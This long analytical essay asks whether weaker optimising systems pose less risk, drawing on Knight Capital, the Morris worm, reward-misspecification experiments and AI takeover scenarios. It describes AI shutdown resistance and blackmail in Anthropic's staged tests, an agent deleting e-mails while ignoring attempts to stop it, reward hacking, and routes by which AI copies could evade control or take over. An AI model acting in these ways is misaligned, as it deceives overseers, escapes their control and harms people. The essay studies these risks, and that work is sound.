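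Suppose each target is worth 100 points and the course has 30 of them. Finishing the race yields 3,000 points, but only once. If a circuit of the lagoon takes 20 seconds and yields 300 points, the agent will have 3,600 points after four minutes and can keep circling.

DeepMind (2020) traces the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a result as well as for the result. This makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour is best unless the extra reward is "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each position on the course has a value, and the extra reward for a move is the change in value. A boat that sailed in a circle would get no extra reward overall, because it would finish where it started.

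The agent optimised its score but controlled only a simulated boat, so OpenAI's researchers could end the game whenever they liked, with no damage to repair. In a real harbour, an agent no more capable than this one could have killed people by behaving the same way.

Choosing a better proxy helps, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that there is a limit to how much. It calls two reward functions unhackable if an agent can never raise its expected reward on one while lowering it on the other. If the agent can choose any stochastic policy, meaning it can randomise its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

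A small example shows why mixing matters.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

C scores highest, B second and A lowest in both columns, but raising the proxy reward can still lower the true reward. An agent that follows C a fifth of the time and A the rest of the time averages 2 on both. If it switches to this mixture from B, its proxy reward doubles while its true reward falls from 9 to 2.

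The theorem doesn't show that an agent will make such a switch, and an agent that stopped at C would do no harm here. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. An agent that could choose only A, B or C would never raise its proxy score by doing worse at the real task. Restricting what an optimiser can do may therefore make up for a poor proxy.

The same paper mentions a circuit, produced by an evolutionary process, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own signal. The designers presumably thought of the circuit board as the process's domain, but the process kept whatever worked in the room, including a circuit that relied on the computers there. The assumption that a weak optimiser stays in its domain is safe for a chess engine but less safe for anything that acts on physical equipment.

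### Correction takes time

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had problems with trading software that followed no strategy. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight accepted this order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, without admitting or denying the findings.

The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders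 with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up without the count that would have stopped it once a customer's order was complete.

The software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 per order. Strictly speaking, it optimised nothing because it had no measure to increase, but without the count it behaved as though no number of shares was enough. Its reach was large because it normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

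All four assumptions held. The software did nothing except trade shares, and it didn't hide, adapt or protect itself. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about the error before the market opened, but staff didn't usually read such messages. As losses mounted, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight eventually stopped the orders, but it lost more than $460 million.

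For damage that builds up steadily, a rough formula is

damage = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to find the cause + time to stop it).

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Its unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit in less than a second, so an automatic cut-off could have prevented nearly all the loss.

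Small accidents with weak systems are also supposed to teach people, but they help only if people draw a general enough lesson from them. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It made changes to prevent that particular mistake, but the SEC found that it had not broadly considered whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

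The harm was large for Knight but recoverable for everybody else. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Its parent company merged with another firm the following year. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires firms to control the risks of their market access.

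### Hiding and resisting without a plan

The Morris worm hid, although it had no goals of its own and optimised nothing. A worm is a program that runs independently and copies itself from one machine to another. Robert T. Morris wrote this one, which began to spread across the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. The network it could reach had about 60,000 computers, and according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, it infected up to 6,000 of them within hours. Experts at universities removed it from most sites within two days.

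The computer scientist Eugene Spafford found the worm on machines at Purdue, his university. Spafford (1991) explains in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the program disguised its name in the list of running programs, deleted its files from the disk once it had loaded them into memory, and regularly replaced itself with a fresh copy. Normally, when two copies detected each other on one machine, one would eventually quit. But one copy in seven never checked for others, possibly because Morris expected defenders to plant a fake copy to make the real ones quit.

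These persistent copies were probably the main reason machines became overloaded. One computer at the University of Chicago recorded over 225 attempts to infect it in one night. If all the attempts had succeeded, about 32 of the copies would never have given way to another copy.

A defender of claim (a), that only optimisers with substantial planning and strategic ability are a serious threat, could fairly reply that the worm did involve planning, but that Morris had done it in advance. This explains why the worm was stopped. Its tricks were fixed, so it could not adapt when people at Purdue found a simple way to keep it out.

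However, the worm also made itself harder to remove in ways that Morris probably didn't intend. Spafford couldn't read an e-mail containing a partial repair because his machines were too busy running the worm. The warning he sent at 8.18 the next morning didn't reach the University of Maryland until 9 that evening. Some sites had disconnected for safety, so they didn't receive the instructions for removing the worm. Machines with only part of the repair were reinfected.

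The worm did no permanent damage, but GAO concluded that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage or exposed sensitive information. The worm would not have needed to plan to do either, and its victims recovered partly because Morris had not programmed it to do so.

Replicators can also adapt to countermeasures without planning if their copies vary. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but ten resistant bacteria in a population of ten million. If the survivors double every hour, there will be more than ten million bacteria again after 20 hours, nearly all of them resistant. Spafford mentions a science-fiction story in which noise on a telephone line changes a computer virus so that the program written to remove it no longer works. Random changes to real software usually break it, so the danger from this kind of adaptation has so far been greater in biology.

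Ordinary correction can favour faults that are hard to see. For example, out of 1,000 faulty controllers, 900 might have obvious faults and 100 subtle ones. If inspectors remove 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, 90 of each remain, and the share with subtle faults rises from a tenth to half. This involves no deception by the controllers, but an owner who trusts the remaining ones because they passed inspection is now more likely to miss their faults.

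### When people disagree about the fault

People also have to agree that something is wrong and be willing to fix it, and they often disagree about social media ranking systems. These systems score each post by how likely a user is to engage with it, which is a proxy for what the user values, and put the highest-scoring posts near the top. They can do this without any plan for the user or for society. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

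To see how well the proxy worked, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political tweets it had chosen. This is good evidence that optimising for engagement didn't give users what they valued, at least for political tweets.

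It is much less clear that such systems change people's politics. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effects of switching it on. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), they assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, but those who switched away from it didn't shift in the other direction. Neither switch significantly affected party allegiance or hostility between supporters of different parties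 (affective polarisation).

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two other experiments, which did affect hostility by changing which posts appeared in an algorithmic feed. One experiment moved hostile and antidemocratic posts down users' X feeds for a week, and the other added more of them. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the opposing party, users who saw fewer of these posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer, and users who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder.

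*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 users over six months. On average, the alternative rankings reduced polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations and had no effect on well-being or support for partisan violence. Users spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

These results don't support the popular claim that engagement algorithms have deeply divided society. They don't rule out larger effects either, because each experiment changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If a whole platform changed its ranking, people might change what they post. Stray and colleagues expect that this would reduce polarisation further, though they haven't tested it.

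Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, and platforms still rank posts by engagement despite the criticism and research. They could change their ranking at any time, and the algorithm would do nothing to prevent this. But engagement brings in money, so the companies have little reason to give up engagement ranking while the harm is disputed. Stopping might not undo its effects either. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who had discovered conservative activists through the algorithm kept following them after it was turned off.

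### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The hardest case for claim (b) is a simple system with authority over something irreversible. For example, a government could let one program launch nuclear missiles whenever a warning sensor's reading passes a threshold, and let a second program set that threshold. The second program is a single-minded optimiser that can adjust only this number, and its only objective is to miss as few attacks as possible. False alarms carry no weight in that objective, so the program keeps lowering the threshold.

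Suppose that the sensor takes a reading once a minute, and that the threshold is now low enough for one reading in ten million to cause a false alarm. There are about 10.5 million readings in 20 years, so the chance of at least one accidental launch in that time is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,500,000 ≈ 0.65.

If an officer has to approve each launch and catches 99 out of 100 false alarms, the chance falls to about 1%, although the two programs are just as stupid as before. Unlike Knight's software, they don't need 45 minutes to do their damage, so the government's ability to switch them off easily afterwards doesn't help.

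The danger here comes from the weapons and the people who connected them, and tossing a coin to decide on a launch would be even worse. But (b) is still wrong, because anyone deciding which systems to worry about has to consider what people have connected them to. A government might also be more willing to give authority over launches to a simple program than to a clever one, because the simple one seems predictable.

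We therefore have to consider capability, reach and reversibility together. Reach determines how much damage a system can do per minute when something first goes wrong. Capability can increase that rate if the system can gain more reach, and it can give the system more time by helping it hide or resist. Reversibility determines how much of the damage remains after people have stopped the system. (b) is a sensible rule when damage builds up slowly and people can repair it, because they have a good chance of stopping a weak optimiser early. That a weak optimiser is easy to correct helps very little if its first mistake is permanent.

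The paperclip factory's crude controller would be fairly safe to run with a cut-off it couldn't adjust. If the same controller ran a chemical works, the cut-off would have to act before any poisonous gas escaped, because closing the valve afterwards wouldn't help people who had already breathed it.

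## How much capability would be enough for a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. A gas leak at a chemical works could kill a whole town without being one, because people elsewhere would survive to close the works and write stricter rules. Writers on AI risk disagree about how capable an AI would have to be to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because they make different assumptions about the advantages it would have without any special ability. For example, it might have millions of copies, or people might already have put machines in charge of most of what it needed.

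| How it happens | What the AI has to be able to do | What it gets from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence takes over | Invent, persuade, plan and fight better than all of humanity | Very little |
| Many human-level copies take over | Plan and work about as well as skilled people, and cooperate in secret | Numbers, from the computers people built to train it |
| An AI uses a narrow trick | One exceptional skill, with enough general ability to exploit it | Machines that already run society |
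| Machines displace people without a plan | Do most jobs better or more cheaply than people | Authority, which people hand over |

### One machine stronger than everybody else

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or other strengths that would let it dominate the world completely. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the opposition. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So the better people keep up their defences, the more capable an AI would have to be.

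The entry also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI could kill everyone with a plague without ever dominating the world, and then stop working because nobody was left to run the power stations. A far-sighted paperclip maximiser wouldn't do this, since it would lose nearly all the paperclips it could have made later. But one that was good at biology and hadn't considered where its electricity came from might, so poor foresight could make extinction possible at a lower level of ability.

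In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that people would lose to a superintelligence. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose", describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as a "dicey affair". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. In the book's main story, an AI gets money by fraud and theft, sets up biological laboratories and spreads a slow disease that only it can partly cure. Desperate for treatments, people give it more and more computing power, which it uses to develop robots that can replace human workers.

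The AI in this story needs every ability on Carlsmith's list: planning, strategic awareness and great skill at tasks that confer power. It gets much of its reach from its victims, though, who give it their computers. If the story is realistic, it shows that superintelligence would be enough for a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a less capable AI couldn't cause one.

### Several hundred million human-level copies

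*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by the former charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trained it would have enough computing power to run a huge number of copies.

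Karnofsky takes his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. With as much computing power as it used for training, the company could therefore run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. Spread over many machines, that is 317 million copies working for a year each. This is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on each one.

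The estimate is sensitive to both assumptions. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His training figure is about ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036, roughly when he supposes the AI arrives. Using Cotra's number for either one cuts the 317 million copies to about 32 million, and using hers for both cuts them to about 3.2 million. But Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions together would give more copies than his, because in her central case the AI arrives later. The number of copies depends on the ratio of training to running computation, so it would be smaller if training a human-level AI took unexpectedly little computing power. If training took only 10²⁷ calculations, the same amount of computing power would run about 317,000 copies.

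Being numerous doesn't help the copies if people can turn off the servers. Karnofsky thinks they would first need a "headquarters", some property where they could run safely. They might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or exploit security holes in their own company's computers to appear to be working for the company while pursuing their own plans.

This takes strategic awareness and planning at about the level of capable people. Large numbers can make up for a lack of superhuman genius, but not for a lack of planning. If 300 million factories each ran a copy of the crude controller from earlier sections, the controllers would cause a huge number of injuries, but none would act to protect the others when their owners started switching them off.

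Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity, "for some weird reason", and leaves the reason for later posts. Whether paperclip maximisers would cooperate depends on what they want. If each copy wants the world to contain as many clips as possible, they all share a goal, and one copy will let people delete it if that helps the others. But if each wants the highest possible reading on its own counter, they compete for the world's wire, and one might expose the others' plot in exchange for more of it.

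A reader of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argues that copies of an AI could work together far more coherently than a company's staff, partly because they could exchange information much faster than people can talk or read. That seems plausible for copies that share a goal, but they would also share their weaknesses. If investigators found a question that made one copy give itself away, they could ask all the others the same question.

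Many people reply to Karnofsky that rival companies and governments would have AIs too, so no single AI could win. He answers that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. He expects some warning signs, such as AIs caught stealing or lying. But he compares the situation to the period before a revolution, when discontented people mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then rise up quickly once they see a chance of winning.

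Limiting the number of copies might not be enough either. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from Carl Shulman, compares a world full of computers that could run human-level AIs to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, a single AI that broke into enough computers to run a few copies of itself could earn money and rent the rest through human allies. How well the limit protected people would then depend on how secure their computers were.

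### A narrow trick in an automated society

Breaking into computers is an obvious candidate for the narrow skill that might let a borderline general AI take over a largely automated society, though Multicore and colleagues don't name one.

Suppose that an AI needs to control five systems (electricity, communications, banking, transport and weapons) and has a 10% chance of breaking into each. If the five use unrelated software and its attempts are independent, its chance of getting into all of them is

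0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same software, a single flaw lets it into everything, and the chance is 10%. The AI is no better at hacking in the second case. The people who chose the software have made its task ten thousand times easier.

After the AI broke in, engineers would try to cut the connections and run things by hand. The AI would have to stop them while keeping the power stations working. Where people do the maintenance, it would probably fail, or succeed just long enough to do terrible damage. But if robots did the maintenance and nobody remembered how to run a power station without a computer, control of the computers would give the AI control of a working society. It would still need enough strategic awareness to know which systems mattered and what people would do next. But society would already provide most of the other abilities that Bostrom's superintelligence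 has to supply for itself, such as the ability to build an industry that doesn't depend on people.

Human carelessness could further lower the capability required. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post from March 2026 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that most takeover stories assume fairly competent defenders and therefore need a brilliant attacker. It instead describes AIs slightly better than people in a few fields, which work slowly with human sympathisers to develop a supervirus. Some of the research appears on public blogs, but objectors lack the power to stop it, and the people who could are busy or believe assurances that there is nothing to worry about.

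The post supports this gloomy view with real mistakes. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce the most explicit text it could. The team was asleep and found out only when the run had finished. An AI agent also began deleting e-mails belonging to the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. It ignored her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

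These cases show that experts can be careless with AI, but the damage was small and people could stop both systems. The cases are weak evidence about whether the same experts would ignore a plot to build a supervirus. They better support the more modest claim that a realistic estimate of how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe should be based on the defences people actually maintain, not the best ones they could build.

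A commenter on the post thinks that AIs that can't improve themselves into superintelligences are much less likely to kill everybody. AI research depends on many things working, so a large enough disaster would wreck the chip factories or laboratories while leaving survivors. They imagine an internet so full of scams, viruses and faulty code that people go back to paper and AI development more or less stops.

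If that is right, moderately capable AIs tend to break the machinery they run on before they can kill everyone. Many disasters would then be large but recoverable, though only while AIs still need people to repair that machinery.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any machine trying to take it from them. Christiano (2019) points out in *What failure looks like* that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. You can use it to find messages that get Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him decide whether voting for her would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to achieve, so Christiano expects them to crowd out goals that are harder to measure.

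A police force might drive down reported crime by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Investors might try to change the world with money from their shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to repair, so they hand the repairs to machines as well, and those machines pursue another measure.

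This version of the clip factory's proxy problem is harder to detect. The factory's owners could try to clip some paper and discover that their controller was making useless bits of wire. In Christiano's future, owners would have to rely on other systems that had learned to produce whatever reports the owners liked best. He thinks there may be no moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really would be getting richer.

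The systems in Christiano's story are very capable, although they have no plan to take over the world. They persuade and deceive so well that human reasoning can no longer compete.

The second half of Christiano's account does involve a kind of takeover. Developers search through a huge number of possible systems for ones that perform well in training. A system that wanted influence would also perform well, because doing so is a good way to gain more influence. Such systems behave usefully until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some of them to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating. This is a treacherous turn by many systems at once, so it again requires strategic awareness. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get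 a medium-sized one to warn them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control peacefully and why they might be unable to regain it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they can't function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by doing work that somebody needs.

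Taylor's alien ruler, Fnargl, had a reason to provide fair courts as long as he needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when machines become better or cheaper than people at almost everything. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets machines decide. Young people stop learning skills that machines are about to take over, so employers have even less reason to hire them. A government that gets its revenue by taxing AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content.

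Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. A simple calculation with invented growth rates shows how the first might lead to the second. In it, people start with all the income, and their income then grows by 2% a year while companies run by AI make the whole economy grow by 10%.

| Years | Human income (start = 1) | Human share of all income |
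|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 47% |
| 25 | 1.64 | 15% |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2.3% |

After 50 years people have nearly three times as much money, so the change may not feel like a disaster. But the amount of land hasn't changed. If people and AI-run companies spend the same fraction of their income on land, people can afford only 2.3% of it. The same would be true of anything in fixed supply, including things that are hard to live without, such as farmland.

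Each machine in this account needs only to do its own job well. That will often involve planning, but the machine doesn't need to represent the fact that it can be switched off. Claim (a), that a single-minded optimiser is a serious threat only if it has substantial planning and strategic ability, seemed most plausible for existential catastrophe, because something has to prevent people from recovering. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would prevent recovery, because a country that went back to human workers would fall behind its rivals. Even a government that regretted the change might not dare to reverse it. If they are right, a permanent loss of control requires very little strategic awareness, but it does require machines that can replace people in nearly every kind of work. That may take more general ability than the narrow trick does.

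Kulveit and colleagues also say that making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough. This limits what people can conclude from developers' own risk ratings. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its model Claude Opus 5.5 as low. Such a rating covers what the model might do against its developer's wishes, so it could be accurate even if thousands of companies were using obedient copies of the model to replace their staff.

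### Whether people would just watch it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds gradual scenarios like this one unlikely because hardly anybody in them fights back. He says Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down. In real societies, people form opinions about a new technology, organise against it and pass laws. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

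People also react to what they expect, and their reactions can have real effects even when the expectation is wrong. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail if enough customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the worst disruption may come from the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before anyone has built it.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, arguing that companies which profit from replacing people will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making the next round of replacement easier. Jedlička is right that this is a claim about politics and that trends in technology can't settle it. Workers who still have jobs can strike, and voters can demand a share of the profits well before their share of income falls to 2.3%.

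But conflict could also encourage automation, because a government that feared its neighbour's automated army would have a strong reason to automate its own, whatever its voters thought about jobs. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't make the outcome safe. People could resist most effectively early on, while their work is still needed, but that is also when they have the least evidence that they need to resist.

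### Whether intelligence turns into power

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the Chinese Communist Party), the political commentator Richard Hanania doubts that even a superintelligence could take over the world. He argues that extra intelligence soon stops being useful, though he calls himself a complete novice on AI and says he has little confidence in the argument.

Hanania thinks that being cleverer makes little or no difference to most problems, because they are either too easy or too hard. Understanding that 5 × 5 = 25 is so easy that extra intelligence doesn't help, while working out how America could bring democracy to China is so hard that it hardly helps. He thinks people overlook this because they are fascinated by the narrow range of things that a genius can do and an ordinary person can't.

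He puts world domination among the very hard problems, because human societies are too complicated to model. A party of three people contains three pairs who might get on or quarrel, while a party of six contains fifteen. In general, *n* people form

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs, so eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹. A chess program can become superhuman by playing against itself, because its simulation of chess is the real game. An AI that simulated human politics would have to test its model on the real world, which it doesn't yet control.

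A paperclip maximiser might instead work in steps, outwitting first its engineers, then its company and then a government. Hanania replies that each step is harder than the last, and that people could use the time between steps to adapt or build other AIs to stop it. He argues that a clever maximiser would realise this and settle for making its company more efficient.

One of his readers answers that the AI wouldn't have to understand politics if it could use brute force. It might create a disease that killed everyone who caught it, along with a vaccine designed to blind people. Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI also disagreed about prediction. One claimed that a sufficiently intelligent AI could simulate any complex system perfectly. Another replied that nobody can measure the starting state of a chaotic system precisely enough. A perfect weather forecast, for example, would require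 knowing the position of every molecule of air. But an AI might not need perfect predictions if its own were much better than ours. That seems right, because generals have won wars with imperfect predictions that were better than their opponents'.

Hanania's conclusion about what the maximiser would do also depends on how it values paperclips. Suppose that taking over the world takes ten steps and it has an even chance at each. Its overall chance is then

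0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

Most people would give up at those odds. But the linear maximiser described earlier would attempt a takeover, now or later, if its chance of success were better than 5 × 10⁻¹³. A maximiser with diminishing returns would keep doing its job, as Hanania predicts.

Diminishing returns to intelligence don't always make weak systems safer. If taking over were easy, every AI above some modest level would be about as dangerous as a superintelligence. Hanania has good reasons to think taking over is hard today, when an AI would have to win over or defeat a great many people in turn. It would be easier in a society that ran on one kind of software, or whose officials ignored obvious warnings.

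His argument is also about making one mind cleverer, whereas Karnofsky's AIs are no cleverer than people and rely on numbers. A very large workforce may solve a problem that a genius can't, as often happens in wars and big engineering projects. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the machines don't need to outwit companies and governments, which have chosen to let the machines make the decisions.

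## What experiments show about capability and single-minded behaviour

Hanania and his critics were arguing about machines that nobody has built, but researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems. They can give a flawed goal to systems of differing ability and see whether the more capable ones do more harm. If so, that gives some support to claim (b), that less capable optimisers are a lesser concern. Researchers can separately test whether systems become more single-minded as they improve. If they don't, the paperclip maximiser is a poor forecast of what very capable AI will be like.

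### The same flawed reward with more ability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting they wrote down the reward they wanted and one or more flawed proxies for it, nine in all. They trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on the true reward. They varied the agents' ability mainly by changing the size of the network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

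With five of the nine proxies, larger agents scored lower on the true reward than smaller ones. In four of those cases the decline was sudden, because agents switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In one case the agent drives a car that must merge onto a busy motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger ones learn to stop on the slip road and never join. Invented figures for 21 cars on a 10-kilometre trip, assuming the stranded car takes three hours to arrive, show why this scores well.

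| | Agent merges | Agent stops on the slip road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 other cars | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of the agent's car | 40 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Average speed (proxy) | 49.5 km/h | 57.1 km/h |
| Average journey (true aim) | 12.1 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The larger network is better than the smaller one at finding behaviour that raises the score, though it has the same goal and no greater understanding of passengers.

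Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward does not reliably catch a bad proxy. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the two were strongly correlated, and agents still exploited the difference. Proxy and true reward moved in opposite directions only in the case of the merging car.

The harm these agents did depends partly on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the epidemic task, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both restrictions and the use of intensive care low on average. It scored worse because the true reward included the political cost of acting before the public could see many people falling ill. In the diabetes task, the larger agent lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. At the prices they used ($0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency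 visit), the extra insulin costs more than it saves if it takes more than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit. Some patients would willingly pay that for the lower risk. The traffic cases are clearer examples of harm.

Larger networks also did no damage with four of the nine proxies. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and so scored more points in the real game too, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane safe at the start of the level. With another Riverraid proxy, a larger network did no harm, but the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

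This is some evidence for (b), since the agents in each setting had the same reach and the weaker ones often did less harm with it. It is also evidence against claim (a), that a single-minded optimiser is a serious threat only if it has substantial planning and strategic ability, at least if "serious" includes local harm. None of these agents knew that it was an AI or that anyone could switch it off. The results do not contradict Thorstad's expectation that more capable systems will learn the wrong goal less often, because Pan and colleagues' agents correctly learned the wrong goal they were given.

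These sudden changes make it hard to predict how a large system will behave by testing a small one. A factory owner could find that a modest controller behaves well, then install one ten times the size and get quite different behaviour. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted agent. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

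### Language models that stop balancing

Pan and colleagues' agents learned by maximising a reward, so it isn't surprising that they behaved like optimisers. Language models first learn to predict text, and people often assume this makes them less likely to pursue one number at the expense of everything else. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested that assumption in *BioBlue* with simple control tasks lasting many steps. In one task the model has to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others it has to keep one or more quantities near a target, as the body does with its temperature, or divide its effort between goals with diminishing returns.

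To see what the last kind of task requires, suppose that a model has 100 units of effort to divide between goods A and B, and that its score is √A + √B. Dividing the effort equally gives

√50 + √50 ≈ 14.1,

while spending it all on A gives only 10. An agent that wanted the highest score would therefore balance the two. One that put everything into A would be maximising something other than the score.

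Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the objectives, but then ignored the targets, increased a quantity without limit, or dropped every objective but one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures systematically resembled those of a runaway optimiser, so the models hadn't merely lost track of what they were doing.

The resemblance has another possible explanation. A language model chooses its next action partly from the record of its previous ones, so a model that has just raised A five times may raise it again because that continues the pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report oscillations in which the models imitated their own earlier behaviour. An experiment could separate the explanations by changing the task halfway through, so that the action that used to raise A now lowers it. A maximiser would look for another action,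 whereas a model that was continuing the pattern would repeat the old one.

The distinction matters for predicting what a more capable model would do, though it would hardly matter to a person whose insulin pump did this. A maximiser should become more dangerous as it gets better at finding ways to raise A, while an imitator might stop doing this as it becomes more capable.

The drift did not require strategy, and it began only after a period of competent behaviour. If a model typically goes wrong after 60 steps, a 50-step test will usually miss the problem.

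### Staged threats and off switches

Other tests in 2025 put language models in situations where strategy would help. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gave AI agents a goal and the freedom to act, then put an obstacle in their way. In the best-known scenario, an agent learns from a company's e-mails that an executive plans to shut the agent down and is having an affair.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of human-sounding descriptions of AI, reproduces part of Anthropic's account of tests on AI models. Models from every major developer in the tests were at least sometimes willing to do things like blackmail people or spy on a company. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, but said it knew of no such case in real use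 at the time.

In the blackmail scenario, as in the argument for instrumental convergence, an agent has a goal, notices that being shut down would keep it from achieving that goal, and finds a way to prevent the shutdown. But the experimenters supplied both the threat and the compromising information, and they left the agent few other ways to respond. The result shows that models can connect these facts and sometimes act on them. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would look for leverage over people in an ordinary office.

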